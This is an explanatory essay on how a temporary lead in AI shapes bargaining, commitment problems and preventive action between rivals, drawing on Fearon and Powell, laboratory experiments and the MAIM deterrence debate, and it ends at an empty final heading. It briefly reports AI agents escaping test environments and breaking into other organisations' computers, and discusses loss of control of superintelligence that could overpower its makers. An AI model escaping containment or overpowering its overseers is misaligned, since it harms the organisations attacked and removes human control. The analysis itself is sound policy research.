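# How a temporary technological lead affects bargaining and commitment between rivals

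## What a technological lead is, and why its expected length matters

A technological lead is the distance by which one actor, the leader, is ahead of its nearest rival, the follower, in a technology. The leader can be a company or a state, such as the United States when it alone had nuclear weapons. A lead lets the leader slow down and be careful, press the follower for an agreement, or try to make a temporary advantage permanent. Which of these is realistic depends heavily on how long both sides expect the lead to last. Political scientists first studied this problem in connection with war, where one state's power rises while another's declines. The same problem arises in artificial intelligence (AI), but on a much shorter timescale. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American lead over China in AI research at a few months.

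The question is pressing in late 2026 because AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. Anthropic disclosed in June that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of its code (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), attributes a drastic acceleration since about the summer mainly to this process. Also that summer, AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' computers. On July 28 employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which had more than 1,300 signers by the think tank IFP's count. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing, which means deliberately developing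 AI below the fastest possible speed so that safety work can keep up. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. A company that slows down alone gives up any lead it has, and the signers said they were turning to a government because every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration (text reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

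### Three measures of a lead

People who say that one side is ahead in AI may mean different things. The capability gap is the difference in what the two sides' best systems can do at one moment. The time lead is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level. A compute lead is an advantage in the quantity and quality of chips for building and running AI. It is a lead in inputs rather than in models, and a side can have a similar lead in the inputs to other technologies, such as uranium or skilled engineers.

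A lead can be measured in capability, time or compute, and it can shrink on one measure without shrinking on the others. Suppose the leader's best system scores 100 on some scale, the follower's scores 80, and the follower gains 2 points a month. The capability gap is 20 points and the time lead is 10 months. If the follower then acquires enough chips to gain 4 points a month, the gap is initially still 20 points, but the time lead drops to 5 months. Suppose instead that the follower uses most of its chips on a single model and matches the leader's 100. The capability gap and the time lead are then both zero. But if the leader owns nine times as many chips, it still has its compute lead and can run roughly nine times as many copies of an equally good system.

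RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) described the United States and China as close to that last case. It predicted near parity in models while the United States held about ten times China's computing capacity. It compared chips to production lines, since a firm with few lines can still build one flagship product but cannot build many or sell them widely. Parrack more recently put the ratio at nine to one. He also estimates that a leading American company with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart might do research only about 1.9 times as fast, because research speed does not rise in proportion to compute. A compute lead therefore helps more with running AI at scale than with pulling ahead in capability.

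The time lead differs from the figure commentators usually quote, which is how many months ago the leader stood where the follower stands today. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calls that figure the calendar lag. In his baseline scenario the calendar lag is six months, but the follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped completely. At the start, about four fifths of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. This source runs out as the follower draws near, so the follower must cover the last stretch with its own research. With the leader's compute, the same follower would catch up in 4.4 months, which is shorter than the lag because it would have more chips than the leader had when covering the same ground. Gan chose these inputs for illustration and did not measure them in any country. In real cases too, though, a follower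 that relies on the leader's ideas is further from catching up than its lag suggests, while one with strong research of its own is closer.

### Size, duration and direction

The expected duration of a lead is how long the parties believe it will last. Their beliefs may be wrong, and the two sides may disagree. They have to base decisions on these beliefs because nobody knows at the time how long the lead will actually last. A leader that wrongly expects its lead to last three years will turn down bargains it would have eagerly accepted if it had known the lead would last only one.

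The size of a lead is a poor guide to how long it will last. A wide capability gap can vanish almost overnight if the follower steals the files that make up the leader's model, or copies some of its abilities by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Parrack concludes from this that the United States cannot rely on its lead until its companies secure themselves against foreign spies. A gap can also offer less protection over time even if its size doesn't change. In Gan's scenario, both sides stop improving their systems but keep adding chips. The capability gap stays the same, but the time the follower would need to close it if it secretly resumed work falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two.

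Whether a lead is growing or shrinking also matters, and many analysts expect leads in AI to close. According to a commentary from the Modern War Institute at West Point, rivals once took years or decades to replicate a discovery, but in AI they take months or even weeks, because the central ideas spread through publications, freely downloadable models and researchers who change jobs. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a 2025 paper, compares $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024 with $9.3 billion in China, and finds that this advantage did not produce a lasting gap in capability.

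By contrast, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a think tank in Washington, expected the gap between the two countries to widen if technical trends held and export controls on chips began to work. It argued that an advantage in computing power compounds, because whoever has the most can train the best systems and also run the experiments that make the next ones more efficient. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who goes further and argues that once AI improves itself quickly, a lead of "mere months" could separate roughly human-level systems from far superhuman ones.

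These forecasts conflict less than they seem to. The evidence that leads are closing comes from existing models, while the argument that they will widen is about what a stock of chips will yield later, under conditions that have only begun to appear. A government could reasonably believe that its lead in models is shrinking and that its lead in compute will soon matter more. Whether a lead is closing or widening determines which side is in a hurry. A leader has reason to act before its lead closes. If the lead is about to widen, the follower is the one under pressure, and it may consider preventive action, meaning force, sabotage or other costly measures that it takes now because it expects its position to worsen.

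### From better technology to usable power

Conversion time is how long it takes to turn a technological lead, such as a better model, into usable military, economic or political power. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) points out that to get from a high test score to working drones, someone still has to source the minerals, build the factories, train the engineers and organise the units that will fly them.

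A lead can be useful even when conversion takes longer than the lead lasts, because the follower has to convert as well. Suppose the time lead is 8 months and each side needs 24 months to field a new weapon. The leader still has the weapon to itself for 8 months, from month 24 to month 32. The length of this period is the time lead plus the follower's conversion time, minus the leader's. If the follower can convert in 12 months, it fields the weapon 4 months before the leader does, even though the leader had the technology first. A country with strong factories and weak laboratories can win this way. Long conversion also gives the follower two years in which it can see the weapon coming and respond by copying, bargaining or sabotage.

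People disagree about how long conversion takes in AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes one side that expects rapid diffusion and points to ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sceptics reply that signing up users is the wrong comparison, and that regulation, liability and the slow reorganisation of firms will delay deep economic use however capable the systems become. Electricity, for example, took decades to show up in productivity figures. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, take seriously the view that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, which would make quick conversion unlikely. Conversion time probably depends on the use, because a system that finds software flaws can attack computer networks without any new manufacturing,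 while a drone fleet has to be built in factories.

### What a leader can do with its lead

The most cautious use of a lead is to slow down while ahead, letting the rival draw closer, to gain time for safety work. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used it to advance alignment (making AI systems do what their makers intend). Bauschard reports Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects, because China would pull ahead if they slowed any further.

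A leader can also use its position as leverage in talks. It can offer things the follower wants, such as chips, access to its systems, or its own restraint, in exchange for limits on what the follower builds. IFP recommends that the United States extend its lead partly to gain "more time and leverage" for managing the risks of automated AI research.

The most ambitious use of a lead is to secure a lasting advantage before the rival catches up. Writers on AI call the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, a position so strong that the leader can keep it indefinitely and overcome any resistance, perhaps by disabling the other side's ability to retaliate. It is doubtful that a short lead could ever achieve this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that very advanced AI might overwhelm a rival with today's systems but give no such advantage over one that is only slightly behind. The follower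 still has to consider the possibility, and this affects the leader's other uses of its lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a leader that would like to prove in advance that it will not abuse such a position, because a follower that doesn't believe it may take preventive action.

These uses all take time from the same lead. In the example with scores of 100 and 80, a leader that stops for six months to work on safety has four months of its ten-month lead left, so it has less to offer or threaten in any later negotiation. A leader that races to make its advantage permanent keeps its lead but gives up the safety work and makes its assurances harder to believe.

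### Bargaining, and what holds a promise in place

Bargaining theory starts from what each side would get without a deal, which may be war for states in a serious dispute and is more likely an unrestrained race for AI developers. Since either outcome brings losses, there is usually something to gain by avoiding it. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) showed that, under very broad conditions, there are settlements that rational states would all prefer to a risky and damaging fight. These settlements make up the bargaining range.

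Suppose two sides dispute something worth 100. If they fight, the leader has a 60 percent chance of taking all of it, and each side loses 10 from the fighting itself. The leader can then expect 50 from a fight (60 minus 10) and the follower 30 (40 minus 10). Any peaceful division that gives the leader between 50 and 70 leaves both at least as well off as fighting. The width of that range, 20, equals their combined loss from fighting, so the more they would lose together, the more divisions both could accept. If both sides thought a race was likely to end in disaster, the range would be wide.

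*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) finds that a bargaining range exists even when a prize cannot be divided, as one might argue is true of being first to a supremely powerful AI. The two sides could, for instance, agree to draw lots for the prize and avoid the losses of fighting over it. But the loser of the draw would have every reason to fight after all.

Rivals may be unable to rely on a deal even if it is a good one. Companies can enforce a contract in court, but rival states have no such court, so a promise between them lasts only as long as keeping it is more beneficial than breaking it. The threat of losing future benefits can make it so, for example, as can verification (ways for one party to check that another is keeping an agreement) combined with the ability to respond in time to a breach.

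A temporary lead can make an agreement hard to sustain. Suppose the two sides settle on 65 for the leader and 35 for the follower. The follower accepts because a fight today would bring it only 30. A year later it has caught up, its chance of winning is even, and a fight would bring it 40. The follower now does better by breaking the agreement, though neither the terms nor either side's character has changed. A leader that expects this may refuse to sign, which is the commitment problem in its simplest form.

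## Why a lead that is about to close makes promises unreliable

When a follower is about to catch up, the leader cannot rely on the follower's promise to keep to today's terms. The leader may therefore refuse to sign an agreement. It may even prefer to secure its advantage now by wasteful means, although a lasting agreement would leave both sides better off.

Fearon developed this argument to explain preventive war, in which a declining state attacks a rising one before the balance of power shifts. In his account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown. Scholars had usually assumed that it attacks because it expects the rising state to attack later, but Fearon objected that war would hurt the rising state too, so it would normally rather bargain. His example is Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. If Iraq had gone on to conquer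 Saudi Arabia, it would have had a great deal of leverage over the United States, which relied on oil, even though it would not have invaded. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, report that widely used textbooks now treat war as a failure of bargaining.

### The premises

Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* starts from four premises. Two sides divide a set of benefits in each period, and neither can bind itself to a future division. Each side can use some form of power to lock in a share of all future benefits. Using that power destroys some of the benefits. The share that each side could lock in changes over time.

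Under these premises, the follower has to make concessions to keep the leader from acting on its advantage, and it wants to, because it also gains from avoiding the destruction. It can offer whatever it has today and promise more later, but the leader will believe only promises that the follower will still have reason to keep once it is stronger. If the immediate concessions and the credible promises are together worth less than what the leader could lock in today, no offer will satisfy the leader.

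This problem can arise without ill will, even if both sides understand each other's aims perfectly and agree on who is stronger and how fast that is changing. Fearon points out that the leader also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight later rather than accept worse terms, the follower would gain nothing from growing stronger, and the leader would have no need to act now. But both sides know that when the time comes, the leader will prefer the worse terms to a fight.

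Fearon applies this logic to July 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, and they expected a stronger Russia to press Austria-Hungary harder in the Balkans. Russia might have wished to promise restraint there to remove the motive for an attack, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. A stronger Russia could push a little further, and Austria would have to put up with it. He thinks this commitment problem made German leaders more willing to risk war but did not cause the war alone, because they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

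### The condition

Suppose that the two sides divide a stake worth 1 in every period. Both value a benefit one period away at d times the same benefit today. The discount factor d lies between 0 and 1, and is higher the more patient the two sides are. The whole stream of stakes is worth 1/(1-d), or 10 when d is 0.9.

The leader would win a fight with probability p now and with probability q from the next period on. The winner of a fight takes the stake in every period from then on, and fighting costs the leader c. Once the probability changes to q, the follower makes the offers and gives the leader just enough to keep it from fighting.

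If the leader fights now, it can expect p/(1-d) - c. If it waits, it can receive at most the whole of today's stake, which is 1. From the next period on it will get only what a fight would then bring it, q/(1-d) - c, and it discounts this amount by d. Peace therefore fails when

p/(1-d) - c > 1 + d(q/(1-d) - c)

Suppose the stake is worth 1 per period, the discount factor is d = 0.9, fighting costs the leader c = 1, and the leader's chance of winning is about to fall from 0.8 to 0.3. Fighting now is worth 8 - 1 = 7 to the leader and waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × (3 - 1) = 2.8, so the leader fights. Yet both sides would prefer to divide the stake 80 to 20 for ever. The leader would get 8 and the follower 2, whereas a fight would bring the follower only 1 if it also costs the follower 1. This agreement would not survive the shift in power, because from the second period on the follower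 would offer the leader 0.2 per period instead of 0.8.

To keep the peace with an upfront transfer, the follower would have to hand over 5.2 in the first period, when the whole stake is only 1. Powell notes in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* that loans or aid from a third party would ease the problem by letting the weaker side transfer more at the start.

If the leader's chance of winning instead falls from 0.5 to 0.45, fighting now is worth 4 to the leader and waiting can be worth up to 4.15. The follower can therefore prevent a fight by giving the leader 0.85 of the first period's stake. The table shows two more cases with the same five-point fall.

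| Leader's chance of winning | d | Value of fighting now | Most it can get by waiting | Does peace hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, then 0.3 | 0.9 | 7 | 2.8 | No |
| 0.5, then 0.45 | 0.9 | 4 | 4.15 | Yes |
| 0.8, then 0.75 | 0.9 | 7 | 6.85 | No |
| 0.5, then 0.45 | 0.95 | 9 | 8.6 | No |

A five-point fall breaks the peace when the leader starts at 0.8 but not when it starts at 0.5, because a dominant leader already takes most of the stake in each period, which leaves the follower little to add as compensation. Patience can also break the peace, because a patient leader gives more weight to the long period in which it will be weak. In most bargaining, patience instead encourages cooperation, because rivals don't want to lose its future benefits. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, report that Tingley found more preventive wars in a 2011 laboratory experiment when the discount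 factor was higher, meaning that future payoffs counted for more.

High costs can keep the peace, but they have to be very high if the shift is large. In the first case in the table, the leader still prefers to fight until the cost reaches 7, which is 70 percent of everything at stake. (Once the cost passes 3, the leader would not fight after the shift even if it got nothing, so waiting is worth only the 1 it can receive at the start.)

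The result also depends on who makes the later offers. Powell shows that a side with more bargaining power keeps more of what peace saves, which partly offsets a loss of strength. If the leader makes the offers after the shift and fighting costs each side 1, a fall in its strength from 0.8 to 0.75 no longer leads to war, because waiting is now worth up to 8.65. A fall to 0.3 still does, because waiting is worth only 4.6. A leader with allies or markets that the follower can't replace may therefore be able to tolerate a modest loss of its technological lead.

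### What can take the place of fighting

In this argument, "fighting" can mean any costly way of locking in an advantage. Powell applies the same condition to rich elites who mount a coup because they don't believe the poor will keep taxes low in better times, and to political parties that expect to lose office and write their policies into rigid rules, even though adaptable rules would serve everyone better. A leader in AI might race past the capability level it considers safe, sabotage a rival's data centres, or cut off trade at great cost to its own firms.

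Many of these measures only delay the follower, which makes them worth much less than a decisive fight. Suppose the leader in the first case can spend 1 to hold its share at 0.8 temporarily, before it drops to 0.2. If the measure works for three periods, it is worth about 2.6, and the leader does better to wait and take the 2.8. If it works for four periods, it is worth about 3.1, and the leader should go ahead. A government considering sabotage or a trade ban would need to know how long the effect will last as well as how much damage it will do.

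A leader can have reason to attack even when the balance of power is stable, if that balance is expensive to maintain. Powell compares the resources a war would destroy with those needed to deter one forever. Suppose two patient rivals together spend 20 percent of their resources on arms every year, and a war would permanently destroy 15 percent. At least one of them would then do better by attacking, since victory would let it stop arming. President Eisenhower had a similar concern about the Soviet Union in 1953.

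*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies the commitment problem to the period before one state develops superintelligent AI, when the trailing side may expect to fall much further behind.

### Slow shifts, hidden shifts and bargains over power

Powell's result concerns large, rapid shifts, but Krainin showed in 2017 that slow shifts can also cause war if they persist. Suppose d = 0.99, so that the whole stream is worth 100, and each side loses 10 by fighting. The leader's chance of winning falls by one point per period, from 80 percent to 30 percent over 50 periods. No single step would cause a war if the leader could make the later offers. But the follower can always wait 50 periods and then fight for an expected 60, which is worth about 36 today, so it will never accept a deal worth less than 36. That leaves the leader at most 64, and it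 can expect 70 by fighting now, so small shifts can add up to war when both sides look far enough ahead.

The model also takes the shift in power as given, whereas Debs and Monteiro argue that the most dangerous shifts result from decisions. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* illustrates their point with Japan and West Germany, whose economies grew quickly relative to the American economy in the 1980s. Both chose not to build powerful militaries or nuclear weapons, and the United States never regarded them as security threats. Iran has not been gaining on the United States economically, but a decision to build nuclear weapons would transform the relationship by protecting Iran from an American invasion.

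If big shifts in power come from a follower's decision to build up, the leader may be able to deter them. A follower has no reason to start a build-up if it knows that the leader would see it and attack rather than allow it, so there is neither a shift nor a war. But if the leader might miss a build-up, the follower may gamble on secrecy, and the leader may act on suspicion, possibly against a follower that is building nothing. On this view, the threat to peace comes from the leader's poor information about what the follower is doing, a problem the basic model leaves out.

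*Peaceful Uncertainty* seems to find the opposite. In its model, states don't know how power will shift and have to estimate it from their own and their rivals' past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars, but less often than in models where everyone foresees the shift exactly. The findings are compatible because they concern uncertainty about different things. A leader has less reason to accept heavy losses to protect its lead if it doubts the lead will close at all, but more reason if it suspects a rival has a secret programme to close it.

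Powell questions how often shifts are large enough to meet this condition. He notes in his later survey that a shift must be larger than everything the two sides would save by avoiding a fight. States can also respond to bad news by spending more on arms, which should keep many shifts from becoming that large. A leader in AI can similarly buy more chips or hire more researchers when it sees a rival approaching, but perhaps not fast enough.

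Rivals can also avoid the commitment problem by bargaining over the shift in power itself. A rising state can limit its own future strength, as states do when they create demilitarised zones or give up armament programmes. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, shows that shifts in power never lead to war if both sides are fully informed and can negotiate over the sources of their power. Fearon had similarly suggested that the old European custom of "compensation", by which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too, was a way of removing their motive for preventive war.

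In the worked example, the follower could do just enough to keep the peace by limiting its growth so that the leader's chance of winning fell only from 0.8 to 0.77. It would then receive about 3 in total, compared with 1 from a fight. But a limit on future strength is another promise about the future, so it helps only if the follower cannot quickly undo it or the leader would notice in time to respond. Giving up a technology is easier to undo than handing over territory or dismantling a factory, because the state's researchers still know the method.

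A concession can make matters worse if it strengthens the side that receives it. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. According to Fearon, a main reason for the refusal was that the Finns expected him to use the islands to press for more. In later work Fearon found that two sides can still avoid war if they can trade territory in pieces small enough that no single transfer abruptly changes the odds of winning a war. Advanced chips raise the same difficulty, because a leader that offers them in return for restraint strengthens the follower's position in the next negotiation. The leader might do better to deliver them in small batches.

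### Experiments with shifting power

Researchers have tested the argument in experiments with students playing for small sums. Quek's *Rationalist Experiments on War* isolated the commitment problem in the laboratory and found that it sharply increased conflict. Abbink and colleagues ran seven versions of a bargaining game with 470 participants in Nanjing. In each round, a leader and a follower divide 10 tokens in each of two stages. The follower makes an offer in each stage, and the leader can accept it or fight for all 20 tokens. Fighting ends the round, and each player loses 5 tokens.

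In the basic version, the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning a fight in the first stage and a 30 percent chance in the second. Fighting in the first stage is therefore worth an average of 20 × 0.8 - 5 = 11 tokens to the leader. The follower can offer at most 10 tokens in that stage, and its promises about the second stage are not binding. Rational players who cared only about their average winnings would therefore always fight in the first stage.

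| Version of the game | Prediction | Leaders who fought in the first stage |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | Fight | 56.6% |
| Leader's first chance of winning is 70% | Peace | 41.0% |
| Follower's offer for the second stage is binding | Peace | 44.3% |
| Two minutes of free chat before each round | Fight | 28.9% |
| Same partner and same roles in all 20 rounds | Fight | 37.4% |
| Fighting costs 9 tokens | Peace | 26.8% |
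| Fighting costs 1 token | Fight | 71.8% |

The theory correctly predicted whether changes in power, commitment and cost would make fighting more or less common. Leaders fought less when the shift in power was smaller, when the follower could bind itself and when fighting cost more. The theory did badly at predicting how often leaders fought, which should have been either 0 or 100 percent of the time in each version. Caution may be part of the reason. In the basic version, a leader offered all 10 tokens in the first stage could take them for certain or fight for an average of 11, with a one in five chance of losing 5. Fewer than half of the leaders who received that offer chose to fight.

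In the basic version of the experiment, followers announced what they planned to offer in the second stage, but these announcements had no detectable effect on whether leaders fought. The leaders were right to ignore them, since followers who reached the second stage offered on average less than half a token out of 10. Free conversation was no more binding, yet it roughly halved the rate of fighting. Pairs who could talk often settled on an equal split, either 5 tokens in each stage or all 10 at the start. In the chat version, leaders rejected a first offer of 5 about 31 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent in the basic version, so some of them evidently trusted the follower to pay the other half later.

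Binding promises helped less than one might expect because followers often promised too little. In 42 percent of cases, the follower's two offers totaled less than the 11 tokens the leader could expect from fighting. Binding promises raised the leader's average winnings from 10.2 to 11.8 tokens but hardly changed the follower's. The follower might therefore be reluctant to pay for a system that made its promises binding.

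High costs deterred fighting most when followers were also generous. When fighting cost 9 tokens and the follower offered all 10 at the start, leaders fought only 7.8 percent of the time. Real rivals with nuclear weapons, or with AI systems they cannot fully control, stand to lose far more than a few tokens. The game was also simpler than real rivalries, because only the leader could start a fight, one fight settled everything, and both players knew exactly when and by how much the odds would change. Participants in the main versions earned about ten dollars each, so the results are better evidence of how people reason through the problem than of how often governments would go to war.

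### The historical and statistical record

Many historical cases suggest that shifts in power can lead to war. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Abbink and colleagues cite Graham Allison's count of 16 modern cases in which a rising power challenged a ruling one, 12 of which ended in war. But a war that follows a shift in power may have had other causes, and Fearon notes the political scientist Jack Levy's view that preventive motives are rarely enough by themselves to cause war.

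Statistical tests face a measurement problem, which Bell and Johnson (2015) set out to address in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*. The theory is about the shifts in power that leaders expect, while the available data record the power that states actually had. This difference matters most in the cases that interest researchers, because if a state attacks early and cripples its rival, the shift it feared never appears in the data. A sound test therefore has to estimate what leaders expected at the time, and that estimate may differ from what they really believed.

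The strongest statistical evidence in Powell's survey came from American state politics. One study found support for the idea that a party gives the governor a veto over individual budget items when it usually holds the governorship but expects to lose its control of the legislature. Another found that Democrats were more likely to impose procedural rules on state agencies when they thought their hold on power was temporary. In both cases politicians accepted a less flexible system to protect their policies from their successors.

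Powell doubted how far this evidence applies to places with weak institutions. In a legislature, a change of a few seats can transfer control overnight because everyone accepts majority rule. Rival states have no such rule, and it is harder to say what would shift power between them so suddenly. He named the realignment of a third party as one possibility. Fearon and Laitin examined 30 civil wars, chosen at random from the 139 that had begun since 1945, and found that changes in foreign support often accompanied the wars' end. Powell still considered it an open question how important shifting power was overall.

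## Why a lead that is about to widen alarms the side that is behind

When a lead is about to grow, the leader's promises become unreliable. The leader may sincerely offer the follower a fair share of markets, chips and influence while the two are close, but it will have little reason to keep to those terms once it is far ahead. A follower that foresees this may prefer to act now, even if acting hurts it, rather than accept whatever the leader chooses to give it later.

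Powell's condition for war applies to a follower that expects to fall further behind as well as to a leader that expects to be caught. Suppose the two sides again divide a stake worth 1 in each period, with a discount factor of 0.9, so that the whole stream is worth 10. The follower has a 40 percent chance of winning a fight today and a 5 percent chance from the next period on. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by 1, so a fight now is worth 4 - 1 = 3 to the follower. If it waits, it can get at most today's whole stake of 1 and nothing afterwards, because by then it would lose more by fighting than it could expect to win. A permanent division of 65 to 35 would be better than fighting for both sides, giving the leader 6.5 instead of 5 and the follower 3.5 instead of 3, but the leader would stop giving the follower its share as soon as the odds changed.

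AI could produce such a shift even if the follower stays the same number of months behind. Suppose the follower is always six months behind the leader. If AI makes research ten times as fast, the leader's latest six months contain progress that would now take five years. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote a forecast of about this size by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if nobody agrees to slow down. The follower would speed up too, six months later, so the leader would have a very large advantage for a short time, and the follower would have to guess what the leader could do with it.

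### The argument that racing defeats itself

The worst outcome for the follower is that the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term in *Superintelligence* (2014), compared the leader's lead with the time AI would take to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that transition takes three weeks and the lead is six months, the leader finishes before the follower starts. If it takes ten years, several projects will go through it at the same time, and probably none will dominate.

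In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine the case for an American race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. The case rests on the premises that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and act rationally to protect their survival. Katzke and Futerman don't defend either premise, but argue that anyone who accepts both should conclude that racing is extremely dangerous.

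If the premises are true, rivals will see the project as a threat to their existence, and they may consider a limited attack on it less risky than waiting. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways a state could race without provoking this reaction. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be nobody to race against. It might keep the project secret, but the energy use, the construction and the movements of researchers would probably reveal it. Or its rivals might expect to win themselves, which requires a race so close that neither side has time for safety.

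A state that got through this period without a war would still have to control the system it had built. A system that could overpower every rival military could also overpower its makers, and the rapid improvement that would make it decisive would leave them little time to develop controls. Even if its makers kept control, the few people in charge of it would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in their country. Katzke and Futerman doubt that American democracy would survive that concentration of power.

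They also explain why a lead that widens slowly is unlikely to become decisive. The follower would see the result coming and could step in, and could adopt much of the new technology in the meantime. But if a lead has to widen quickly to become decisive, their warning about war is harder to support, because a preventive attack also takes time to decide on and prepare. A leap that takes three weeks might be over before the follower had understood it. The danger of war is greatest if the lead widens fast enough to become decisive but slowly enough for the follower to notice, or if the follower acts years early on a forecast.

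The danger of a race is not enough to keep states out of it. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, American leaders believe that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control of it. They also believe that if they hold back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it, which they consider just as bad as losing control. They would therefore build it, knowing that they risk human extinction.

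Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma, in which each wants to hold back if the other does. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and its rival gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will, so even weak evidence of restraint would be enough.

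The result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9, a state would do better to hold back only if it thought its rival was more likely than not to do the same. If it were worth more than 10, each side would do better to race whatever the other did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) presents research suggesting that the real race could take this form. The disagreement is largely about how bad it would be to win. A government confident of controlling both the technology and the people in charge of it will value a solitary victory far more highly than Katzke and Futerman do. The illustration also gives both sides the same payoffs, whereas a leader that is pulling away has more reason than the follower to expect to win.

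### Threatening to disable a rival's project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the same fear to keep the peace. It argues that a state pursuing superintelligence on its own endangers every other state, whether it keeps control of the system or loses it. Its rivals would therefore threaten to disable the project, by means ranging from covert sabotage to physical attack, and the threat would discourage states from trying to build superintelligence alone. The paper calls this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear powers from attacking each other. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* reviews the debate that followed and treats the proposal as a prediction that great powers will use force to stop a rival racing toward superintelligence.

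MAIM works only if the follower recognises the danger, can tell when a rival's project is approaching the critical point, and can disable it with consequences it is willing to accept. The leader must believe all of this and prefer stopping to being attacked. If these conditions hold, MAIM has an advantage over a race. *Against racing to AGI* points out that states in a race try to slow their rivals while speeding up themselves, whereas under mutual deterrence both slow down.

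The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak on timing. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everybody can recognise, whereas under MAIM a state has to act before the danger appears, based on its own estimate of a rival's progress. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney expect the rules of engagement to be much less clear to states than they are in nuclear matters. They warn that the race could lead within a decade to confrontations more dangerous than the Cuban missile crisis.

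A simple calculation shows what a follower would have to believe before attacking. Let w be the probability that the leader's advantage will become decisive if nobody interferes, s the probability that an attack would prevent this, L the follower's loss from being dominated, and C the expected cost of attacking, including any retaliation. The attack is worthwhile if

w × s × L > C

Suppose the follower puts its loss from domination at 100, the chance of domination at 50 percent, and the chance that an attack would prevent it at 40 percent. The attack is then worth up to 20. If a nuclear war would also mean a loss of 100, and the follower ignores all other harms from attacking, it will attack only if it puts the risk of war below 20 percent. If it puts the chance of domination at only 5 percent, the risk of war has to be below 2 percent. Most of the arguments about MAIM concern one of these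 quantities.

### Can the follower see the lead widening?

David Abecassis points out in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that any plan to stop dangerous AI by force assumes there is some level of progress that outsiders can detect while intervention could still prevent the creation of systems smarter than people.

Outsiders can see a large data centre but not how capable its models are. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage doubts that external signs alone could show even whether computing power is serving civilian or military purposes. AI that improves itself makes outside assessment harder, because a company could switch its existing chips from serving customers to research without building anything. The follower might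 therefore know the leader's compute lead fairly accurately and still be wrong about the capability gap.

Rendall and colleagues add that nobody can count AI systems as they count missiles or planes, and that tests of what the systems can do are imprecise and often wrong. The two sides may therefore disagree about which is stronger. One side may also enter a confrontation without knowing how badly a secret cyberattack has weakened it. Both sides could then go to war expecting to win.

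The strategist Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that stability depends less on the actual rate of progress than on what leaders believe about it. A follower might attack a project that was years from success, or ignore one that was about to succeed. Sarah Kreps, another contributor, thinks the main danger is the long period of uncertainty before very advanced AI arrives, and that a faster, more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous because it leads companies and countries to neglect safety. These views are compatible if openness rather than speed is what calms rivals, since states could be open with one another while moving more slowly.

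Governments may also fail to take the danger seriously. Abecassis argues that powerful states might not have the foresight to consider aggressive measures against a racing rival, as do Wildeford and Delaney. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (AI Frontiers) that national security officials will understand the stakes. They expect even a country's allies to be gravely concerned if it lets AI systems design their successors with minimal oversight, because a loss of control would endanger them too. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while it remains theoretical. This would make a preventive war less likely, but it would make governments less careful about losing control of AI.

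### Would an attack work?

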